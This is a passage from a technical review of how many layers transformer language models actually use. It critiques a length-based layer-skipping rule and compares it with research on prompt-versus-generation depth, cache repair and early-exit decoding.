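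Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the massive values follow the same course in Llama and Qwen models. They jump early on, stay roughly level for many layers, and fall near the end, when one or a few late layers add values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen2.5-7B, the MLPs of layers 4 and 5 produce the jump, and layers 27 and 28 cancel it. The layers in between typically add values to the affected components that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the massive values.

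Here is what the rule does with such a token, using invented lengths:

| Layer | Length before and after | Progress | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 12 | 2 | 0 | Used |
| 2 | 12 → 15 | 3 | 0.8 | Used |
| 3 | 15 → 5,000 | 4,985 | 3,986 | Used |
| 4 | 5,000 → 5,002 | 2 | 3,986 | Unused |
| 5 | 5,002 → 5,001 | −1 | 3,989 | Unused |
| 6 | 5,001 → 60 | −4,941 | 7,941 | Unused |

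Layer 4 makes as much progress as layer 1, but it would now need nearly 4,000 to be marked used. Layer 6 makes almost the largest change of any layer but is still marked unused, because it shortens the vector.

Shi and colleagues also found that after the jump, the first token's state is nearly the same for different inputs. Its usage pattern would therefore barely change with the question, and would indicate little about which layers the model needs to answer it. Only a few tokens in a text behave like this, so they can't explain a low average over a long prompt. But they could distort the figures for short prompts, so an analysis should report them separately.

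### The experiment on Llama, Mistral and Qwen

Shemiranifar applied the rule with $\alpha = 0.8$ to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shemiranifar scored each model with all layers running and again with the unused layers skipped, on MMLU, BoolQ and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Layer usage was recorded separately for prompt processing and response generation.

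The two results that Shemiranifar puts forward in the abstract are both improvements:

| Model and test | Score with all layers | Score with skipping | Layer usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU without worked examples | 69.24 | 71.29 | About 30% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, GPQA Diamond | 13.88 | 18.36 | About 70% in both phases |

Shemiranifar claims improvement only on certain tasks, but claims more broadly that models don't activate all their layers for every token, that the layers they activate differ between processing the prompt and generating the response, and that how activation varies with depth differs between model families. Grids for individual responses show which layers the rule counts as used, with a row for each layer and a column for each token of the prompt and response. The pattern changes from token to token.

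Qwen has the most striking profile, because the rule rarely counts its middle layers, 4 to 17, as used. This band ends about where Goel and colleagues found that length starts to rise steeply. The simplest explanation, as in the first worked example, is that the state gains some length at the start, very little over many layers, and then a lot near the end. This explanation does not require the middle layers to be idle.

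Shemiranifar cites the small length changes in these layers as further evidence that the model seldom uses them. But the rule defines usage by length changes, so they can't independently support that finding. Independent evidence could come from the direction of the updates or the effect of removing the layers. The experiment's only such evidence is that the scores hold up when the model skips them.

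A usage of 30% means that a token keeps about 8 of Qwen's 28 layers on average. Even if the rule marked all of layers 4 to 17 unused for every token, those 8 would have to come from the other 14 layers, so the rule must also mark many of the early and late layers unused. Fixed removals do the most damage near the two ends of a network, which makes a higher MMLU score harder to explain.

### Are the gains real?

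Qwen's gain on MMLU is unlikely to be due to chance. The test has about 14,000 questions, so a gain of 2.05 points means roughly 290 more correct answers. A score near 70% on that many questions has a standard error of about 0.4 points. If we treat the two runs as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.55 points, and the gain is almost four times that. Comparing the runs question by question would normally make the error smaller. Testing nine combinations of model and benchmark makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance, but one this large would still be uncommon.

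A real difference in score can come from how many answers the scoring program can read, even if the model's knowledge is the same. If the program searches the model's text for an answer, it marks the question wrong when it can't find one. If the model gets 72% of its readable answers right, making another 2.8% of its answers readable would raise the score by 2 points.

This worry seems to apply to Mistral on GPQA Diamond. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, or about 50 of the 198 questions. The intact model scored 13.88%, or 27 or 28 questions. Random guessing would score that low less than once in a thousand attempts. Many of the model's answers are probably missing or in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise, though a model could also score this far below chance by systematically choosing wrong options.

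Suppose Mistral was only guessing, and got 25% of its readable answers right in both runs. Given its scores, 56% of its answers would have been readable with all layers and 73% with skipping, so better formatting would account for the whole gain. Counting the readable answers in each run and computing accuracy on those alone would show whether skipping improved the answers or only their formatting.

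The gain is also small for a test of 198 questions. It is 4.48 points, or about nine questions, and the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 3.7 points. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of questions, so the published figures may be averages over several runs. Averaging would reduce the error from random sampling of the answers, but the small number of questions would still be a limitation.

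### Three corrected answers

Shemiranifar also suggests that skipping layers can correct hallucinations, a term Shemiranifar uses for false answers in mathematical reasoning. The evidence is one problem per model, from a collection of competition mathematics. The intact model gets its problem wrong, and the model with skipping is credited with the right solution.

The clearest example is from Llama, where the task is to find the point at which the lines $s = 9 - 2t$ and $t = 3s + 1$ meet. The intact model gets the substitution wrong and answers (3, 3). With layers skipped, the model substitutes correctly, obtains $7s = 7$ and gives the right answer, (1, 4).

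In Mistral's example, a function equals $x^2 + 9$ below −5 and $3x - 8$ from −5 upwards, and the model has to add up all the values of $x$ for which the function equals 10. The only such value is 6. With skipping, the model reaches 6, but its reasoning is muddled. It gives $x = 1$ as the solution for $x < -5$, later lists −1 instead, and then rejects −1 for violating the condition $x \ge -5$, which −1 satisfies. The intact model's reasoning is no better, and it also calculates 18 divided by 3 as about 6.33.

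Qwen's problem is to find how many positive integers $k$ give $kx^2 + 10x + k = 0$ rational solutions. The intact model answers 1. With skipping, the model checks the values in turn, correctly finds 3, 4 and 5, and states that there are three. It then starts a closing sentence but gets stuck repeating the word "three". Wang and colleagues saw the same kind of looping in reasoning models after removing one or two layers, so this output looks as much like damage as like a correction.

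Three selected examples can't show that skipping corrects more answers than it spoils. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness (temperature 0.6), so the intact model might have solved any of these problems on a second attempt. The examples for Llama and Qwen use $\alpha = 0.98$, while the benchmark runs used 0.8. A fair test would fix the threshold in advance, sample many answers to every problem with and without skipping, and count how often skipping turns wrong answers right and right answers wrong.

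### Thirty percent beside other ways of skipping

Fixed removals of far fewer layers do much more harm. Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU scores in the first Qwen models collapsed to chance once about 20% of the layers were removed. Goel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself, without retraining, and skipped the layers that changed the hidden state's direction least, but never two adjacent layers. The model kept 82% of its GSM8K score with two of its 28 layers skipped and 42% with four, whereas Shemiranifar's rule skips about 20.

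Two differences could help reconcile these results. GSM8K requires a written solution, which is much more fragile than choosing an option on MMLU. And Shemiranifar's rule chooses layers for each token, so it can skip a layer only where it isn't needed. But the second difference doesn't explain much in Qwen's case. If the rule rarely keeps layers 4 to 17 for any token, it usually does the same thing as removing that fixed block, which is half the model.

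Skipping that varies from token to token can also be very destructive. In Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), *What Layers When*, the comparison that Shemiranifar's experiment lacks is a random baseline: at each layer, a fixed share of tokens, picked at random, misses the layer. Laitenberger and colleagues compared this with their own method, which trains a small gate for each attention part and each MLP and skips the tokens with the lowest gate values. These are their average scores for a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama model:

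| Computation saved | Written answers, random | Written answers, gates | Scored by probability, random | Scored by probability, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 49.0 | 46.3 | 36.7 |
| 15% | – | – | 34.7 | 38.8 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 49.0 | – | – |
| 30% | 0.1 | 45.6 | 30.4 | 32.9 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 35.0 | – | – |
| 60% | – | – | 30.4 | 31.0 |

The random scores in the first row come from the model without any skipping. When a fifth of the computation is skipped at random, the model can hardly write a correct answer. The gates do far better, which shows that the choice of layers and tokens matters a great deal, at least in a model trained to cope with skipping. But on tests that score answers by probability, the gates have almost no advantage when 60% of the computation is saved. Given these results, it would be remarkable if a rule with no training could skip 70% and improve on the intact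 model.

The first row also shows that comparing only a full run with a skipped run is misleading. On written answers, the gated model scores 49.0 without skipping anything, while the original scores 36.5. The gain comes from the gates or the training that came with them, and it remains when a fifth of the computation is skipped. Shemiranifar's models had no such training, but a gain after masking could still come from a side effect of the masking, such as a change in answer format. Testing a second kind of skipping with the same usage would help to reveal that.

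Activations can sometimes identify layers that a model can do without. Goel and colleagues applied their similarity rule to LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which starts from a masked text and fills it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA's first 13 layers barely change the state's direction, with similarities above 0.95, and the model kept 94% of its GSM8K score with six layers skipped. Qwen has no such run of layers and lost most of its score with four skipped. The two models differ in their data and training as well as in how they produce text, so the cause is uncertain. Still, the contrast fits the idea that small changes in the state's direction predict safe skipping better than small changes in its length.

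### What the mask does, and how to check it

An experiment can report low layer usage without removing much computation. Shemiranifar describes the skipping as masking. Every layer still runs so that the rule can measure each layer's progress, and the program sets the activations of unused layers to zero. Shemiranifar acknowledges that this saves no time. The choice of which activations to set to zero matters a great deal.

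If the program zeroes the layer update, the token's state passes on unchanged, which is the usual form of layer skipping. If it zeroed the whole state, the token would lose everything it had accumulated, including its embedding, and a model that did this at most layers could hardly score 71% on MMLU. The mask may also reach only part of the calculation, so that some of what an "unused" layer computes is still passed on.

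A layer marked unused for one token may still affect later tokens through attention. Suppose the rule marks layer 10 unused for the token "France" and drops its update there. The key and value for "France" at layer 10 may still be in the cache, and a later token may attend to them. The model would then be using layer 10 to process "France", but the usage figure would not count it. In Laitenberger and colleagues' method, a token that skips a layer carries its state up to the next one and reuses the keys and values from the layer below.

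A program can run the full model, mark the unused layers, and then run the model again without them, or it can decide which layers to skip during a single run. In a single run, each skip changes the states and lengths that determine later decisions. The two procedures can therefore mark different layers for the same token, and a usage figure from one may not apply to the other.

A replication should therefore first check that the code skips the layers it marks unused. When the rule marks a layer unused for a token, that token's state should be identical before and after the layer. Masking every layer should pass the bare embedding to the output head, and the model should produce nonsense. If the answers remain sensible, the mask isn't removing the computation.

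The next test is to remove layers 4 to 17 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for every token, without a halting rule, and run MMLU. If the score stays near 70, Qwen doesn't need half its layers for this test, and the earlier pruning results need an explanation. If it falls to about 25, then either the score depends on the rare tokens for which the halting rule keeps those layers, or the mask doesn't fully block the layers marked as skipped.

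The rule could be tested against two alternatives that skip the same number of layers for each token, one choosing them at random and the other by direction instead of length. Later tokens often direct much of their attention to the first token, and Shi and colleagues found that this begins in the layer right after the first token's sudden jump in length. Random skipping will sometimes remove that jump, which may disrupt every token that follows. Shemiranifar's rule keeps the jump because it counts as a large amount of progress. A random control that skips no layers for the first token would therefore show whether the rule does anything useful beyond protecting the layer where the jump occurs.

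Finally, a replication should report layer usage at the token that produces the answer, as well as the average across the prompt. On a multiple-choice question, the model chooses its option at the last token of the prompt. In a 100-token prompt, that token could use all of the layers while the other 99 used 28% of them, and the average would be only 29%.

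## Do prompt tokens and generated tokens need the same layers?

An average over a 100-token prompt mixes two kinds of work. At the last prompt token, the model predicts the first token of the response. At the other 99, its predictions are unused because the next token is already in the prompt, so these positions can affect the response only through their keys and values.

The architecture limits what late layers can contribute at an early prompt token. A layer computes a token's key and value from the state that enters it, before it adds its own update. In a 32-layer model, layer 32's update to an early prompt token affects nothing, because there is no later layer to compute a key or value from it. Layer 31's update can affect the response only through attention in layer 32, and layer 20's only through attention in layers 21 to 32.

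The model uses each generated token first to predict the next token and then, like a prompt token, as context for later tokens.

### Skipping a layer for earlier tokens only

Csordás and colleagues tested how much the late layers do for later tokens, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, with ten random GSM8K problems. They first measured the size of each layer's update relative to the state it enters:

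$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}$$

On average, this ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. The drop is steepest for attention. The updates also change direction at about the same depth. Through much of the first half they point partly against the state, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing information. In the second half they point along it, which would strengthen what is already there.

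They then skipped one layer, $s$, and measured how the update of each later layer changed. With $u_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$ for the update in a normal run and $\bar u_l$ for the update in the run without layer $s$, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar u_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert}.$$

If layer 30 normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when layer 20 is missing, the difference has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the change is 3/5, or 0.6. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and problems. They also measured how much the output changed, using the length of the difference between the token probabilities with and without the skipped layer.

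Skipping a layer in the second half of the model for every token had little effect on the updates made by the layers after it, but it affected the predictions about as much as skipping a layer in the first half. The second-half layers seem to adjust the current prediction without relying much on each other's results.

In the second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues isolated the effect on later tokens by skipping the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measuring only after it. The later tokens still ran every layer, so any effect had to reach them through keys and values. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model now barely changed later tokens' updates, except for a few layers at the very top. It also changed later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half did.

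The exceptions among the top layers may come from the first token. In Llama and Qwen models, one or a few late layers cancel that token's very large activations, and skipping such a layer would pass them on to the layers above. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

The chosen position can fall anywhere in the text, so the experiment compares earlier tokens with later ones rather than prompts with responses. If the result holds generally, a generated token also needs its late layers mainly to predict the next token.

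### Ten problems and the largest effect

Csordás and colleagues used maxima because a late layer might matter only rarely, when a problem calls for a deep computation, and an average would hide such a case. A low maximum means that no token in any of the ten problems showed a large effect. A high maximum is much less informative, because a single unusual token can produce it.

Taking the maximum can also make unequal layers look equal. The output measure cannot exceed about 1.41, which it reaches when all the probability moves from one token to another. A layer that causes this shift at one position in a thousand gets the same score as a layer that causes it at every position. So the finding that early and late layers matter about equally for the current prediction is about their largest effects, and their average effects could differ a lot.

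The small sample mainly weakens the claim about later tokens. If a late layer matters to later tokens in one problem out of fifty, a random sample of ten problems would miss it with probability $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. The late layers' true worst case is at least as large as the one measured, because adding problems can raise a maximum but can't lower it.

Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, in the instruction-tuned 70B version and, less clearly, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Qwen 3 32B is a partial exception. Its late layers also have little effect on later predictions, but its early layers seem to gather information about each token separately until around layer 40 of 64, where a single layer moves most of that information to later tokens.

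Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They report that layers in the second half influence later tokens much less at every size, and that the profiles are similar across sizes. They plotted these results without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how closely the sizes agree. They used the same procedure, including the maxima, so their work extends the finding to new models but doesn't test whether it depends on how the effect is measured.

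### Skipping the last third of the layers for the prompt

Skipping one layer at a time does not show whether a model can do without many late layers at once. He, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on instruction-tuned models in *POP*. They first estimated each layer's importance separately for prompt tokens and generated tokens. For each kind of token, they multiplied the outputs of the layer's attention part and MLP by a gate $g_l$, where 1 is the normal layer and 0 skips it. To estimate the layer's importance, they took the slope of the model's loss with respect to the gate at $g_l = 1$, squared it, and averaged the squares over sample texts.

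In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer importance for generated tokens rises with depth and peaks in the final layers, where importance for prompt tokens falls to nearly zero. Part of that fall is automatic, because the last layer's update to a prompt token can't affect the loss. The importance estimate also extrapolates the effect of removing a layer from a tiny change in its gate, so experiments that actually skip layers are better evidence.

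He and colleagues therefore skipped the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the final one, without retraining. The skipped layers still computed keys and values, using the state from the last layer that ran. The final prompt token and all generated tokens went through the whole model. For comparison, they deleted a quarter of the layers for all tokens, chosen by block influence. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

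| Test | All layers | Last 10 layers skipped for the prompt | 8 layers deleted for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.33 | 67.43 | 65.80 |
| GSM8K | 79.68 | 77.26 | 0.38 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 68.29 | 64.63 | 0.00 |
| HotpotQA (questions about several documents) | 55.66 | 53.48 | 3.81 |

The two methods may not leave out the same layers, but the gap on written answers is very large. Deleting late layers seems to do most of its damage at the tokens from which the model generates its answer.

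Further tests on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a 36-layer model that also accepts images, varied which layers the prompt tokens missed:

| Layers skipped for prompt tokens | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.50 | 65.49 |
| Last 20% | 83.09 | 65.46 |
| Last third | 80.21 | 63.13 |
| Last half | 78.54 | 34.69 |
| Last 60% | 38.51 | 5.45 |
| First third | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Every third layer | 56.48 | 6.81 |
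| Last third, including the final prompt token | 77.33 | 11.45 |
| Last third, with no keys or values there | 2.05 | 1.18 |

Skipping the last half of the layers lowers the GSM8K score by three points but cuts the HotpotQA score nearly in half. Csordás and colleagues ran their main experiments on GSM8K, whose problems are a few sentences long, so their finding about the second half may not hold for prompts that require the model to find and combine facts from long documents.

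The final prompt token matters far more on HotpotQA than on GSM8K, probably because a HotpotQA answer is only a few words long and a poor first token can ruin it, whereas a maths solution can open in many ways. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect in Huginn, a model that applies the same layers over several rounds. When the other prompt tokens received 16 rounds, cutting the final one from 32 rounds to 16 lowered HotpotQA accuracy by 1.74 points.

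The last row of the table shows that the model can do without the updates that the last third of its layers make to prompt tokens, but those layers still need to attend to the prompt when they process generated tokens. The cached values they use for this can be quite inaccurate. When the last third was skipped for prompt tokens, the cosine similarity between the cached values and those of the full model fell as low as 0.46, but the similarity of the attention outputs at generated tokens stayed above 0.96. He and colleagues think that averaging over many tokens smooths out the errors in each one.

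### Does accuracy hold on long prompts?

Averaging should help less when the answer depends on one short passage. In *RidgeFill*, Johnston and Smith (2026) tested He and colleagues' method on facts hidden in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct retrieved 94.1% of the facts, down from 99.8% when every layer ran. Qwen3-8B retrieved 98.7% either way. On eight tasks with long documents, Llama's average score fell from 49.7 to 42.8, a much larger loss than He and colleagues found on their two long-document tasks.

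Johnston and Smith also tried to separate two possible causes of errors when layers are skipped: missing computation and input in the wrong form. When a model skips layers 14 to 36 for a prompt token, layer 30 still has to compute a key and value for that token, using a state that looks like layer 13's output. For each late layer, they fitted a linear map that predicts the layer's usual input from the state at the point where full processing stops. The map cannot recover information that this state lacks. They ran the last 4,096 prompt tokens through every layer and counted only facts placed before those tokens.

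With 13 of 36 layers run on the earlier text, Qwen3-8B found 44.0% of the hidden facts when the state was copied to the later layers unchanged, and 93.7% with the maps. So most of the information the late layers needed was already present after layer 13, and much of the damage from plain skipping came from the form of that information. Llama needed more layers. Even with the maps, it found only 60.7% of the facts with 12 of 32 layers, but it found 98.7% with 20.

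The average prediction loss would not have shown this improvement. Retrieval more than doubled with the maps, but the loss on tokens that Qwen3-8B couldn't copy from earlier in the text rose slightly, by 0.019 nats. Most tokens in a document are predictable from nearby text, so errors in the distant prompt barely affect them.

Training can remove much of the remaining need to run prompt tokens through late layers. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) ran prompt tokens through only the first 24 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. The last eight layers had no access to those tokens, except for the marker that opens the text. After instruction tuning under this restriction, the model averaged 51.2 over eleven benchmarks, against 51.4 for a model tuned normally. When prompt tokens went through only 16 layers, the average fell to 45.4.

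When the normally tuned model was given no further training, hiding the prompt from its last four layers barely changed its HotpotQA score (55.3 instead of 55.4), but hiding it from the last eight cut the score to 37.5. This shows that an ordinary model does use late access to the prompt, although the trained result shows that a model can learn to do without it.

Hiding generated tokens lowers the score more than hiding prompt tokens does. When Oh and colleagues also stopped generated tokens from attending to one another in the last eight layers, again with training, the average score dropped from 51.2 to 47.2. This is consistent with late layers having little effect on later tokens, because a key or value in layer 28 can carry information that the model computed in layer 10.

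*PDTrim* (2025) argues instead that prompt processing is more sensitive to pruning than generation, because an error there affects the states of all the prompt tokens at once, while an error in one generation step starts with a single token. *OverFill* (2025) likewise uses the full model for the prompt and a pruned, retrained part of it for the response. The disagreement shrinks when we account for the depth of the skipped layers, because neither phase is more robust at every depth. Skipping the first third of the layers for the prompt reduced Qwen3-VL's score to nearly zero, as expected from the argument in *PDTrim*, but skipping the last third lowered it only slightly.

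### Why the usage figures barely differ

Under Shemiranifar's L2 rule, the share of layers used differs little between the phases. The largest gap is ten points, for Llama on MMLU, which uses 53% of its layers in one phase and 43% in the other. Often there is hardly any gap. But these averages don't show whether the two phases use the same layers. A ten-layer model that used layers 1 to 4 for the prompt and 7 to 10 for the response would have a usage of 40% in both.

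The rule can also mark the same layers as used in both phases when some of them matter in only one. Suppose it marks layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 as used for every token, so usage is again 40% in both phases. Suppose also that later tokens depend on the updates that layers 1 to 6 make at prompt tokens, and that each new prediction depends on all ten layers. At prompt tokens, the rule then counts layers 9 and 10 as used although their updates don't affect the answer, and it counts layers 3 to 6 as unused although their updates do affect it.

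There is good reason to expect something like this in real models, because the same weights process both kinds of token and pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token at every position. Its late layers will therefore refine predictions throughout the prompt, whether or not those predictions are used. So the L2 rule can count the final layer as used at a prompt token where that layer's update cannot affect the response.

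Shemiranifar's rule may even favour the layers that matter least to later tokens. It scores updates highest when they point along the state, and in Llama 3.1 70B such updates are typical of the second half. Hu and colleagues find that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, updates switch from pointing against the state to pointing along it between layers 17 and 20, depending on the task. Layers 4 to 17, which the rule rarely counts as used, end at about the same depth. Skipping the marked layers for the prompt alone, and then for the response alone, would show whether similar usage in the two phases means that skipping does similar damage.

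## How early can a model stop and still give the same answer?

At each generated token, a model uses its late layers mainly to predict the next token, and some next tokens are easy to predict. After "The capital of", the model's prediction may stop changing well before the last layer. Early-exit methods try to detect when this happens and skip the remaining layers.

### The procedure

After each layer, the program applies the output head to the current state to get a provisional prediction. It then computes a score for how likely that prediction is to stay the same through the remaining layers. If the score reaches a threshold, the program outputs the token. Otherwise it runs the next layer and tests again.

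Here is an invented example for an eight-layer model and the prompt "The capital of France is":

| After layer | Top token | Its probability | Similarity to previous state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 3 | the | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 4 | a | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 5 | Paris | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 6 | Paris | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 7 | Paris | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 8 | Paris | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A rule that requires a top probability of 0.8 stops after layer 6 and outputs "Paris". A rule that stops once two layers in a row have the same top token stops after layer 3 and outputs "the". A rule that requires a state similarity of 0.95 stops after layer 4 and outputs "a". An oracle with access to the final prediction stops after layer 5.

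Schuster and colleagues tested three signals for deciding when to stop in CALM, their early-exit system (2022): the gap between the two highest probabilities, the cosine similarity of states at successive layers, and the output of a small trained classifier. With the same loss of quality allowed on news summaries, the model used an average of 3.75 of its 8 layers with the probability gap, 6.49 with the classifier and 7.97 with state similarity. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) also found state similarity nearly useless in a small Qwen2.5 model, where its rank correlation with whether an early prediction was acceptable was between −0.12 and 0.11. A state can nearly stop changing before the prediction is right, as at layer 4 in the example.

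Probabilities are a better signal, but computing them requires a multiplication by the whole vocabulary matrix. Kaplan calculates that one test takes as much computation as 2.4 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.2 of the 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most practical systems therefore test at only a few depths.

An exit rate doesn't show how many layers the tokens skipped. *TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) reports that 100% of prompt tokens exited early in an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, but 95% of them exited at layer 31, where at most one layer remained.

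### Keys and values that nobody computed

A token that exits early leaves gaps in the key-value cache, which matter when a later token runs deeper. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, and *FlexEE* (2026) describe the usual repairs:

| Repair | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| State copying | Each skipped layer computes a key and value from the exit state | They are only approximate |
| Key-value copying | Later layers reuse the exit layer's keys and values | They don't match the later layers' queries |
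| Masking | Later tokens ignore the exited token in the layers it missed | Context is lost |
| Recomputation | The program runs the missing layers once a later token needs them | Much of the saving is lost |
| Decreasing exits | No token may run more layers than the one before it | One early exit limits all later tokens |

State copying takes only one matrix multiplication per skipped layer, according to *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (2024). When Shen and Zou timed four methods on Llama 3.2 1B, the model's own layers took the most time with masking, even though masking appears to need even less compute than state copying. Tokens had to run through more layers to make up for the lost context.

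Schuster and colleagues measured the effect of state copying separately from the effect of wrong tokens. Their oracle ran each token through the layers until the top prediction matched the final layer's, so only the copied states could change the text. It used 1.53 of 8 layers on average, and its summaries scored 38.24, against 38.32 for the full model. When they copied keys and values instead of states, the score fell to 23.02. Each layer has its own matrices for making queries and keys, so a key from layer 2 is in the wrong form for a query in layer 7.

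The small loss from state copying fits the finding that late layers at earlier tokens matter little to later tokens. But the figure of 1.53 layers doesn't apply to a model like Llama. Schuster and colleagues used T5, which reads the input with a separate stack of layers, the encoder. The encoder always ran in full, and they counted only the layers that write the output. They had also trained the model to predict the next token from each of those output-writing layers.

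In Shen and Zou's own fix, a token that "exits" still goes through most of the computation. It continues through compressed copies of all the remaining layers, with weights stored in 4 bits, and these copies produce the missing keys and values. The method makes generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. It shows that the late layers tolerate lower precision, but not that the token could skip them.

### Training a model to stop early

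Ordinary training scores only the last layer's prediction. An intermediate state therefore has to be useful to the layers above it, but it doesn't have to be in a form that the output head can decode.

In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) first looked at how early an ordinary model reaches its final prediction. They gave Llama-1-7B one coding problem and applied the output head after every layer. Tokens needed an average of 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect rule for when to stop would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop seems easy to predict, but it needed all 32 layers. For another token, the model predicted "range" as early as layer 7, changed its prediction between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

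They then changed the training in two ways. The first was layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training, never the first layer and most often the last. In their further training of Llama-2, the rate for the last layer was 10%. The second was an early-exit loss, which penalises wrong predictions read from intermediate layers, with larger weights for later layers. All layers share the model's one output head. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

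| Test | Last layer, ordinary | Last layer, LayerSkip | Layer 16, ordinary | Layer 16, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
| MMLU | 46.0 | 43.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| Natural Questions (open answers) | 25.1 | 23.2 | 0.06 | 4.07 |
| GSM8K | 14.3 | 12.2 | 0 | 2.05 |
| HumanEval | 13.4 | 15.9 | 0 | 4.88 |

Training cut perplexity at layer 16 more than two-hundredfold but raised the MMLU score there by only 1.3 points. The ordinary model could already choose among MMLU's four answer letters fairly well at half depth, although it couldn't write text there. Even after training, stopping every token at layer 16 ruins most written answers.

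LayerSkip's results are little evidence of how many layers an ordinary model needs, because its training changes how the model uses them. The early-exit loss trains intermediate states into a form the output layer can decode, and layer dropout makes the model rely less on its late layers. If the trained model's prediction stops changing at layer 10, that may be a result of the training, and the original model may have needed layer 25. LayerSkip is good evidence about what transformers can learn to do, but measuring the depth that existing models use requires tests on models with unchanged weights.

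### How much can recent models skip?

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, ran such tests. They defined an early-exit adaptability score that combines the layers saved by an exit with how closely the exit resembles the final output. For a model with $L$ layers, exiting after layer $\ell$ saves the share

$$w_\ell = \frac{L-\ell}{L}.$$

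The cosine similarity $S_\ell$ compares layer $\ell$ with the last layer. It can compare states, but Wei and colleagues chose logits as the main signal. A linear mapping turns $S_\ell$ into a number $\tilde S_\ell$ between 0 and 1, and the score is an average over all possible exits:

$$A_\ell = \tilde S_\ell^{\,\alpha}\, w_\ell^{\,1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{EAS} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} A_\ell$$

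The weight $\alpha$ sets how much similarity counts relative to savings.

The score does not measure the share of layers that a model can skip. With 32 layers and $\alpha = 0.5$, it would be 0.67 if every layer's logits matched the final ones perfectly, and still 0.47 if every layer's cosine similarity were zero and the mapping turned zero into 0.5. Real models score between 0.35 and 0.59.

Wei and colleagues compared eight models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Mamba families layer by layer, using 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. In Llama2-7B, similarity to the final layer rises early and smoothly. In Llama3-8B and the Qwen models, it stays low for most of the network and climbs steeply near the end. Qwen2-7B's logits have low or negative similarity to the final ones through most layers. By contrast, the logits of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, are very similar to the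 final ones from early on, though the order of the highest-scoring tokens keeps changing. In Mamba-130M, the smallest model, similarity fluctuates too much to show a clear trend.

They then ran an oracle. At every token it runs the whole model, compares each layer's logits with the final ones, and outputs the token predicted at the earliest layer whose similarity reaches a threshold. For each model and benchmark, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while accuracy fell by at most five percentage points:

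| Model | MMLU, all layers | MMLU, with exits | Layers skipped | GSM8K, all layers | GSM8K, with exits | Layers skipped | EAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% | 21% | 17% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% | 37% | 33% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% | 73% | 0.32% | 85% | 82% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% | 24% | 0.00% | 53% | 53% | 0.00% | 0.36 |
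| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% | 54% | 51% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 69% | 7.26% | 61% | 57% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

These savings are small. On MMLU, Llama2-7B skips an average of 1.5 of its 32 layers per token, and Llama3-8B skips an average of one layer for every 17 tokens.

Some of the full models score poorly in this setup. Qwen2-7B's 24% on MMLU is no better than guessing among four options, so that row can't show which layers the model needs to answer correctly. Qwen3-8B's 41% is also suspiciously low, given that the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 69% in Shemiranifar's runs. The scoring program may have failed to extract some correct answers. Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so a five-point loss is a difference of five questions.

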